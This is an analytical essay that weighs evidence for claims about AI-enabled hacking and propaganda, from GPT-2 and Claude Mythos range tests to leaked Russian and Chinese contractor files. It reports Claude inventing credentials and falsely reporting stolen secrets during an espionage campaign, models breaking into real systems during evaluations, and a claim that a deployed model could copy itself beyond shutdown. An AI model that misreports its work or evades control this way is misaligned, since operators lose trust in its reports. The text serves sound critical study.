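In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent English. It published a paper, some samples and a version less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model, saying that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Newspapers nonetheless described the model as too dangerous to release.

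Many machine-learning researchers complained that OpenAI was getting publicity from GPT-2, a model nobody else could examine, and that the secrecy would hold up academics more than propagandists. The second complaint proved sound within months. By August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, had rebuilt a model of the same size for about $50,000 in cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

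The timing is consistent with the investment theory, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But OpenAI had shown that the model wrote fluent text, the third step on the capability ladder, and had said only that misuse was possible. Most of the exaggeration was in the headlines. OpenAI did overestimate the danger of GPT-2 itself, which has been free to download since 2019 without causing the feared flood of spam and fake news. Its fears fit later models better, since machine-written spam and fake news sites became common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

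### The espionage campaign

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in November 2025, when it reported that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. It called this the first reported espionage campaign of its kind. On the ladder, the claim ranks as use against real targets with some effect.

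Anthropic also published facts that made its story less frightening. Claude had invented usernames and passwords, and had reported stealing secret information that was actually public, as the accountants' institute ICAEW noted in its roundup that month. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company interested only in raising alarm or only in advertising Claude would have left them out.

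Anthropic made one large error that made the attack sound more alarming. The first version of its announcement gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which lowers the rate by a factor of hundreds or more.

Security specialists complained mainly that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Reports of this kind normally list them, and without them nobody outside could confirm the intrusions or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Some specialists also doubted that spies could get so much useful work out of a model that often refused or disappointed its ordinary users. LeCun, still at Meta, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were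 manipulating him. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released open-weight models and stood to lose from rules against them. Other evidence from the time also pointed to more modest capabilities. In research cited by ICAEW, Google found that existing AI attack tools were still at the testing stage and not very successful.

The complaint about indicators was justified, and later events haven't resolved it. The percentage is still one company's estimate, and it can mislead, because an AI can carry out nine-tenths of the steps in an operation while people make all the hard choices. The broader doubt, that attackers could not yet get AI agents to do most of the work in a real intrusion, lasted about a year. By November 2026, organisations in several sectors were telling British officials about such attacks. Those reports make Anthropic's account of 2025 more believable, but they can't confirm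 its details or its attribution to China.

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too capable at hacking for general release. It gave access to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this effort as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software.

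Anthropic published a good deal of evidence about its model Mythos, but some of it was weaker than it first appeared. In one test, Anthropic gave models a stripped-down copy of the Firefox browser that lacked important defences. Mythos turned flaws into working attacks in 72 per cent of attempts, against about 1 per cent for its predecessor. Nearly all of those successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, the full success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic published both figures, but people who wanted to show a leap in capability quoted the larger one.

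This time the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that neither builds such models nor sells protection against them, also evaluated Mythos independently, using simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and finished the range in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly and judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* gave more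 weight to AISI's other finding, that Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. That is roughly right, but AISI used set puzzles and a simulated company, while Anthropic's boldest claim was about undiscovered flaws in software that people use every day. Better evidence on that claim came later, from the number of repairs. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

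Epoch AI sets out another objection from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair argument against anyone who expected release to lead directly to disaster, but a poor one about what the models can do. It relies on the absence of real-world effects, which are the top step of the ladder, to judge performance under test, which is two steps below. AISI found that both models had far exceeded its earlier trends for progress in hacking, though it could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

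The institute kept building harder ranges, and models kept solving them:

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (stronger security controls) | None |
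| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. Zero Energy was a harder test because its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both models found routes nobody had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also lists the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

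In April, testers could not yet call Mythos reliable against better-defended networks. That limit held for less than eight months, at least for networks without human defenders. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, reports that the institute admitted the speed of progress had caught it off guard too. On the same day as the results, an NCSC official called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

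Anthropic's warning about Mythos therefore holds up as a claim about capability. Nobody knows whether the restricted release prevented any harm, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without it.

### The "limited window" and the day after

On August 27, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined others in signing an open letter. They said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attackers could use AI against targets such as hospitals and technology companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Many of the more than 100 signatories sell AI, security or both.

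The companies could cite incidents involving their own models. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, as Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Executives' forecasts soon went well beyond the letter. Amodei wrote in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning".

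Ciaran Martin said Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects this and other objections from security professionals. A former Anthropic employee had said that nobody could unplug a deployed model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that Anthropic's best models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne thought the incidents were serious but complained that people were using them as an excuse for "doomer arguments". SentinelOne sells conventional defences, so it too benefits from the message that they still work.

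In October the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The companies expected it within 6 to 12 months and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Sean Lawson, who has long studied the American debate on cybersecurity, traces this kind of scenario in *The Day After 2* (2026) to a 1983 television film about nuclear war and to 1990s exercises by the research organisation RAND. In a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

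Lawson accepts that organisations should plan for disasters. He objects that a company can use a scenario as marketing aimed at Congress, and that reporters then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. This is a good objection, because a rehearsal shows what its organisers fear but adds no evidence that the disaster will happen. But the long run of failed predictions doesn't show that the new prediction is false, since attackers in 1996 had no AI agents.

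People who sell no AI models also exaggerate. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, takes apart an article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies. Marcus had written that AI agents "may have" helped in an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not mention AI agents. Experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods. Lawson identifies four habits in such writing:

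- conflation, which lumps hacking, deepfakes and disinformation together as one large threat;
- strategic ambiguity, in which words like "may" leave readers to supply the accusation themselves;
- appropriation, which borrows the fear from one event to warn about a different kind;
- determinism, which presents a forecast as something that will certainly happen.

Readers can easily spot all four in a text without knowing its author's motives. This is useful for cases like the Marcus article, which someone who checked only for a financial stake in selling AI would not have flagged.

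### What happened in the autumn of 2026

Until September, the attack figures supported the sceptics. In the spring the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since the previous October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but on September 22 Alexander Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He reported much the same on November 3 in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

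Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had therefore begun while officials were still describing it as a future threat, which is a reason not to conclude much from a few quiet months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without such tools. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime.

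Martin's article gives no count of the attacks. The NCSC also described them as noisy and easy to detect, so its account may leave out stealthier attackers.

Japan has published counts of unauthorised access to personal data, but they provide little information about AI. Companies reported 303 cases in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. These figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies. The widely quoted total of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

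It is uncertain how much of the rise AI caused. The introduction to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but the article later presents this only as something people think. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can hit many companies, so some of the 830 reports may describe the same break-in. The jump is too large to ignore, and it coincided with the increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC was seeing. But like the security companies' statistics, it can't show what share of the attacks involved AI.

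On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* had forecast AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. That forecast now looks too slow, although the two statements cover different places and targeting a power company is not the same as cutting off its power.

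One of the least dramatic warnings fits these events best. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, and that attacks on systems without the latest security fixes would increase. The August open letter also fits well. Its signatories warned that there was little time to prepare, and the NCSC dates the rise to the following month. But the autumn's events are not proof of sophisticated new attacks, because British officials saw old weaknesses and familiar tools. The events also don't support the idea that danger comes mainly from each company's newest model, since much of the activity used cheap open models some way behind the frontier.

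Some sceptical claims were soon out of date. On October 28 Jones listed years of industry warnings about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and wrote that "none of that has come to pass". Jones accepted that AI attacks on infrastructure were a serious risk, and less than six weeks later the FBI was describing campaigns of that kind. Anyone who had taken the quiet summer as a sign that Mythos-class hacking skills would stay in the laboratory was also wrong, at least about AI-assisted hacking in general. The specialists in Johnson's article were more accurate in saying that established security controls could manage most of the danger. The NCSC reached the same conclusion after seeing the attacks.

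No published evidence from the autumn shows a botnet close to taking over the internet, a frontier model copying itself across the world's computers, or an attack that shut down a country's banks or water. Amodei's forecast and the one in the Axios report both have deadlines in 2027, so neither has failed yet.

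## What do leaked contractor documents show about a rival's capability?

Many leaked contractor documents were written by people with something to sell. Governments hire private companies to run influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to shape opinion, usually through fake accounts or sites. A contractor has to persuade its client that the last campaign worked before it can sell the next one. Readers can allow for the sales pitch in public claims by security companies and AI developers, but they may miss it in leaked files, which look more trustworthy because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them.

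Files from two contractors, the Social Design Agency (SDA) in Moscow and GoLaxy in Beijing, have leaked since 2024. Researchers have good reason to think both sets of documents are genuine, but much less reason to believe everything the companies wrote in them.

### What is in a leak

A contractor's files contain documents written for different readers. The leak behind Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine*, an investigation of Russian influence in Africa and Latin America, contained 1,431 pages, including strategic plans, campaign summaries, staff biographies and accounting records. Each kind of document can support a claim only up to a certain step of the capability ladder.

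| Document | Usual reader | Highest step it can support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal or sales slide | Client | Claimed |
| Screenshot of a running tool | Client or engineers | Built |
| Test result or fault report | Engineers | Working under test |
| Progress report | Client | In use, if it names posts or sites that outsiders can find |
| Invoice, budget or travel record | Accountants | In use |
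| Chat log | Colleagues | In use |

Leaked contractor documents cannot establish that a capability had an effect, because that evidence has to come from people outside the company. A proposal is still useful as evidence of intent. Chat logs are often the most informative, since staff complain to each other about problems they would never mention to a client.

Researchers have to check authenticity first. For the SDA files, *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) cites intact metadata, files still in the company's online storage, and names and dates that matched earlier investigations. Ideally, researchers check every file, because a forger can insert a false page into a real leak. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* describes a Russia-linked campaign in which someone altered a journalist's stolen documents before releasing them. Even a perfect check proves only that the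 company wrote the document, and a genuine sales slide can still be entirely false.

Travel records are harder to fake for a client's benefit. In Forbidden Stories' *Russian agents*, reporters used airline tickets and budgets to show where a Russian network had sent people. Their map distinguishes countries with confirmed teams from countries the network had targeted but where nobody could confirm its presence.

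### The Social Design Agency

The SDA became known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and copied the websites of newspapers such as Bild and The Washington Post. Each copy carried one planted story, while its other links led to the real newspaper. Staff posted comments on social media to draw people to the copies. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the company's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian news site Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, analysed the files in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, and discussed them on a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

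The SDA promised the Kremlin political results. It aimed to weaken Western support for Ukraine and, as the newsletter onepercentrule notes in *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, to raise the vote share of the far-right AfD in Germany. The AfD's share doubled from about 10 per cent in the 2021 election to about 21 per cent in 2025, and a contractor could claim that as a success. But those years also brought a war, high energy prices and a bitter argument about immigration. Rid found that the SDA mostly amplified themes already present in each country's debate, so it is very hard to tell how much the company contributed.

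The audience that outsiders could measure was small. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service counted about 800,000 views in nine months, or roughly 3,000 a day. The SDA's own figures are much larger because they count what it sent out. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by pdjukes, reports that the SDA produced 33.9 million comments and nearly 40,000 pieces of content, including 4,641 videos, in the first four months of 2024. That is more than 40 comments for every view the Bavarians counted in nine months, though not every comment was meant to attract readers.

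The comment figure is also hard to reconcile with a staff of little more than 100, who would each have had to post about 2,800 comments a day. In the logs Rid read, uneven gaps between a post and its screenshot suggested that people were doing the work by hand. Either bots produced most of the comments elsewhere or somebody inflated the total. Linna (2025) has since repeated the figures in a research report for European defence planners, describing them as the amount that the company "disseminated".

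The company had few results to show, so it reported how much attention it had attracted. Staff translated Western press coverage of the Doppelgänger campaign into Russian, sometimes pasted in newspaper logos, and compiled it into reports, apparently for the presidential administration. In some reports, they boasted about the exposure before giving any figures on the campaign itself. One spreadsheet listed 163 press stories. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Kremlin mentioned the exposure and the name "Doppelgänger", which the people who exposed the campaign had given it.

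The company also claimed credit for things that were happening anyway. According to FinChannel, the company wrote in its records that it had created a meme mocking Ukraine's President Zelensky that Elon Musk shared and that gained 86,000 reshares. Anyone can check that Musk shared a meme, but not that the company made it. Rid thought the company's internal record-keeping was too shallow for its claims of credit to count as proof.

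Rid argues that Western alarm made the SDA more effective by helping it win money. The files show that the company used the coverage as a sales pitch, but they are weaker evidence that the coverage is why the Kremlin paid. Libero Reporter's *The Kremlin's invisible war* (2025) reports that the company got more funding after the uproar over Doppelgänger, though Russia was at war and spending heavily on propaganda anyway. Rid's claim has the same gap as the company's own claims, because nobody knows what the budget would have been without the publicity.

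Rid says that too little exposure helps an adversary as much as too much, and he prefers exposure that takes away the adversary's websites and accounts. Some of this had already happened to Doppelgänger. EU DisinfoLab (2024), which had published research on the operation since 2022, judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" it.

The US Justice Department emphasised "cutting edge AI" when it announced action against Doppelgänger in September 2024. Rid found one example of AI use in the leaked files, a June 2023 memo telling staff to run memes through ChatGPT in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He assumed that the company had also used AI for some text, though this is nearly impossible to prove from a short comment. Bouchaud and colleagues also describe the company's use of ChatGPT for advertising material. The files therefore support the claim that a propaganda contractor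 used widely available commercial tools.

In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Lund University researchers Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) used the leak to assess the SDA as a whole. They concluded that Doppelgänger's impact had been overestimated and that the SDA had turned countermeasures to its own advantage. The university's summary attributes the overestimate more narrowly to "some Western analyses". Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter such campaigns, published the report. This makes the finding more believable, because the agency gains nothing from news that a famous campaign achieved less than people feared.

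They found the company capable of harm. Doppelgänger was only one of its techniques, and Libero Reporter puts Moscow's spending on the wider network at more than €600 million a year. The company's weaknesses included outdated analytical tools and a habit of producing so much material that the material lost its effect.

A line from Pamment and Tsurtsumia, quoted by onepercentrule, reads "Being discovered is success." This describes the company's sales method well, but it is a poor test of whether a campaign worked. If being debunked counts as much as persuading someone, nearly any outcome except being ignored is a success. That standard suits a contractor, but an analyst who adopts it will hardly ever be able to report that a campaign failed.

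Bouchaud and colleagues found a wider reach than the Bavarian count suggests. The leak contained 480 screenshots of the tool that advertisers use to manage their Facebook campaigns. The researchers used these to work out what the SDA typically paid per thousand views and how often viewers clicked, then applied those rates to more than 8,000 Doppelgänger advertisements already found on Facebook. They estimated that after the European Union sanctioned the SDA in July 2023, the advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks there and earned Meta, Facebook's owner, at least $338,000. That is about 15 clicks per advertisement, at $2.75 per click. The advertisements also reached millions of users, who could take in a cartoon's message without clicking on it.

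The study's evidence is strongest on whether the company did what it claimed. Software that recognises an image even after small changes matched 76 of the 452 cartoons in the leak to 360 advertisements that had run on Meta's platforms. About two-thirds of the matched cartoons appeared within a week of their creation. These matches show, without relying on the SDA's word, that the advertising campaign reached the fourth step of the ladder, in use.

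### From cloned newspapers to pigs' heads

A second Social Design Agency (SDA) leak, in 2026, makes it harder to dismiss the company as a fraud that profited from its own bad press. The leak includes proposals, screenshots of technical systems, chats and a user directory, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

In September 2025 vandals left severed pigs' heads, each marked "Macron", outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. Serbian courts later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a leaked "Report on Operation Pig's Head". The report contains previously unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before the attack, and ends with a long list of press coverage, much like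 the SDA's earlier reports.

The photographs show that the report's author had inside access, and the convictions show that the attack was real, not invented for a sales pitch. Who ran it is less certain. The courts blamed the intelligence service, but the leaked files, many of which have no clear author, point to the SDA and the presidential administration.

Pamment saw "a pattern of reckless escalation" in these files. That seems right about the kind of operation, which went from copying newspapers in 2022 to hiring vandals in 2025. A planning document, dated May 2023 in its metadata, had already mentioned a "special contingent" living abroad that could take part in protests. A reader of the first leak could reasonably have dismissed this as another boast, but might well have been wrong.

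Other claims in the new files still rest on internal reports alone. One is that a false story about Armenia's prime minister buying a villa in Marseille got more than 10 million views. Another is that a false story about a Dubai flat for Zelensky's mother got 86 million. Investigators exposed the Marseille campaign in 2025, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*, so outsiders can confirm the operation but not its audience. The plans for 2026 include an "AI News" project that would make hundreds of videos for France, and an AI-driven database aimed at Germany that supposedly already holds over 200,000 pages. The videos are on the first step of the ladder, and the database may be on the second.

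Even an admission of weakness can be part of a contractor's pitch for funding. Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* reports that the SDA recognised that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source". The SDA's proposed remedy was a new research institute in Israel, which would need funding.

### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a data company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of the company's documents in Mandarin. He worked through them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, August 2025) reported that the source was apparently an employee angry about pay and conditions.

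The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that gathers social media posts, builds profiles of individuals, and prepares messages for fake accounts to spread. GoLaxy wrote that it had profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and that it tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures. Most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

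The New York Times reported that GoLaxy had not mounted a campaign in the United States, and that the documents left it unclear whether the company had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Other published accounts were more alarming. In a guest essay for the newspaper, Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* described an "AI persona army", and Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) referred to "unprecedented speed and precision". SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* said the documents indicated that GoLaxy was using AI tools to influence American politicians.

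Benson and Goldstein were more careful in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a long conversation from that October. Asked how effective GoLaxy was, Benson said that the company claimed success in Hong Kong, "but these are the documents making that claim", and that nobody had analysed it objectively. When he first read the files, he couldn't tell whether GoLaxy was also overstating its government connections. He pointed out that the party GoLaxy worked against in Taiwan won the 2024 presidential election, although it might have won by more without the campaign.

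The diagrams in the documents show older kinds of neural network. Goldstein said the two researchers learned from GoLaxy's website that it had partnerships with the AI developer DeepSeek and the supercomputer maker Sugon, and from these they "were able to start to extrapolate" where it was heading. That was a fair guess about direction, but The Record described GoLaxy as already using DeepSeek to animate its fake people. DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, so documents from 2020 and 2022 cannot describe its use. The documents do mention AI tools for writing and rewriting text, and GoLaxy has since said that DeepSeek improved its monitoring of public opinion, but neither shows that GoLaxy had an army of personas.

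News reports disagree about which members of Congress appear in the leaked documents, which shows how easily such details change in retelling. The New York Times counted 117 "current and former" members, while Defense One reported "at least 117 sitting" lawmakers. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. Somebody may have mistaken the number of a Congress for a number of people, or the documents may contain both lists. Vanderbilt has published the files in Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so someone who reads Chinese could settle the question.

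GoLaxy denied having a bot network, working on elections or being affiliated with any government body, and said it used mainly open-source data. Much of this is hard to believe. The company began removing references to its national security work from its website after reporters contacted it, and former American officials said that US spy agencies had confirmed its work for Chinese intelligence. *Nine Takeaways from the GoLaxy Documents*, an analysis of the files by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab, identifies about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen. Even if GoLaxy's denials are false, its sales slides may still exaggerate what it can do.

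GoLaxy described hundreds of lifelike fake accounts, but Doublethink Lab identified only four with confidence, partly because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Four is a minimum, since good fake accounts are hard to find. But GoLaxy admitted in the documents that creating convincing accounts in bulk without getting caught was a bottleneck.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of China's opinion-management industry, reports that the accounts found were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on Facebook. This suggests that GoLaxy had built its databases, was using some fake accounts, and was at most testing the autonomous persuasion that made the headlines. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information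 operations and considers GoLaxy very important, told The New York Times that the question was "whether the Chinese can actually do the things they say they can".

Ohlberg also warns against underestimating the industry. Many Chinese firms sell similar services, mostly to local officials worried about criticism at home. Generative AI now helps the firms make up for a shortage of staff who write well in foreign languages. Even crude networks can silence critics by reporting their accounts in bulk or flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment.

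The leaked files are also old by AI standards, and they set no upper limit on what GoLaxy could do by late 2026. Goldstein described an experiment in which his team took people's details from LinkedIn, had a language model write each person a tailored invitation to present a paper far away, and followed up with an AI-generated phone call. Between 70 and 80 per cent clicked through. He gave no sample size, and persuading someone to click on an invitation is much easier than changing how they vote. Still, the experiment is evidence, independent of any contractor's claims, that tailored messages can work in a test.

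### When the client can check the goods

Contractors' claims have been more accurate when the customer could inspect what it bought. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, product manuals and chats in which staff complained about low pay. A year later the US Justice Department charged eight of the company's employees with hacking on behalf of Chinese security agencies, and said i-Soon had billed about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. An agency that buys access to an inbox can check whether it can read the emails, which limits how much the contractor can exaggerate.

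Team Jorge, an Israeli group led by Tal Hanan, sold hacking and persuasion. Journalists posed as clients and published their findings in February 2023 through a consortium that included The Guardian and Le Monde. Hanan showed them the private accounts of Kenyan political figures, and the reporters later confirmed that a message he sent from one account had reached its recipient. They also had his group spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on social media, had died, which helped them trace the group's fake accounts. Hanan claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level elections and succeeded in 27. Nobody has confirmed the 27 successes, and it is hard to see how a client could have.

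Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, did obtain personal data on a large number of Facebook users, up to 87 million by Facebook's estimate. But the company also advertised a special ability to sway voters by targeting their personalities. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly in common use, and that its staff had worried internally about the gap between its public claims and what it did.

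In all three cases, outsiders confirmed that the contractors had access to accounts or data. Team Jorge and Cambridge Analytica became famous for claims that they had changed elections, but those claims remained unproven.

### Effort, reach and effect

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, reads contractors' reports by the rule that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". A contractor can count its posts, accounts, staff and money, and increase them at will, but these are measures of effort and don't show whether the material changed anything among the people who saw it.

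There can be a large gap between the size of an influence operation and its reach. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which got no likes. In 2026 X (formerly Twitter) announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy policy. Politicians were soon talking of 200,000 Chinese accounts stirring up opposition to data centres. OpenAI had earlier exposed what looked like part of the same network and found no evidence that its posts had spread much beyond the network's own accounts.

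Careful researchers can add to threat inflation by accident. EU DisinfoLab's *Using IMS to strengthen technical attribution and disruption* (2026) warns that when several groups report the same operation under different names, it looks like several operations.

DiResta and Josh Goldstein, also at Georgetown, have used leaked operational documents to study how states and their contractors work. In the conversation with Rozenshtein and colleagues, she described a Russian contractor that boasted that only 1 per cent of its accounts were caught. The contractor could not have known the true rate, because it could count the accounts that a platform closed but not the ones that investigators were quietly watching. Chinese contractors' files tend to list how many messages the contractors posted but not how people responded.

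Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed a way to measure spread without relying on the operators' own figures. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations by where outsiders can see the material travel:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
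4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

An analyst can apply the scale within days, using public posts. It would have helped check the SDA's 163 press stories, because many of them reported the discovery of the campaign, and a newspaper that exposes a fake site is not spreading the fake story. The scale still measures reach more than effect. An operation can enter the top category by calling for violence even if nobody obeys.

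States can also make their material look more widespread than it is. *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2025) shows that states now combine open state media with covert accounts. According to the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, Russian outlets have cited tweets from "journalists" whom Russian troll factories had invented. An analyst who missed the connection would conclude that the material had spread from social media to the press, when the operators had staged that spread.

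AI creates a harder problem for the scale. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but has limits for those that do not need a wide audience. An AI persona that spent six months befriending one parliamentary aide would stay in the lowest category even if it succeeded completely. Goldstein and Benson worry about this kind of operation, and low engagement figures would not rule it out.

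SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. That is the right standard for claiming a campaign worked, but analysts can rarely meet it. Benson wants to run experiments that would meet it, but says researchers must first learn to detect the fake accounts.

Until then, the lack of a measurement doesn't show that the effect is zero. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) cites a review that found strong evidence that long mass media campaigns change beliefs and even votes, but much less evidence about social media. The same paper notes that intelligence agencies have used this uncertainty to exaggerate the impact of their own influence operations for bureaucratic gain. Rid found Cold War examples of people who overstated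 how clearly they could show an effect and later admitted that they had done it for money and promotions.

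## Do agency budgets bend intelligence estimates?

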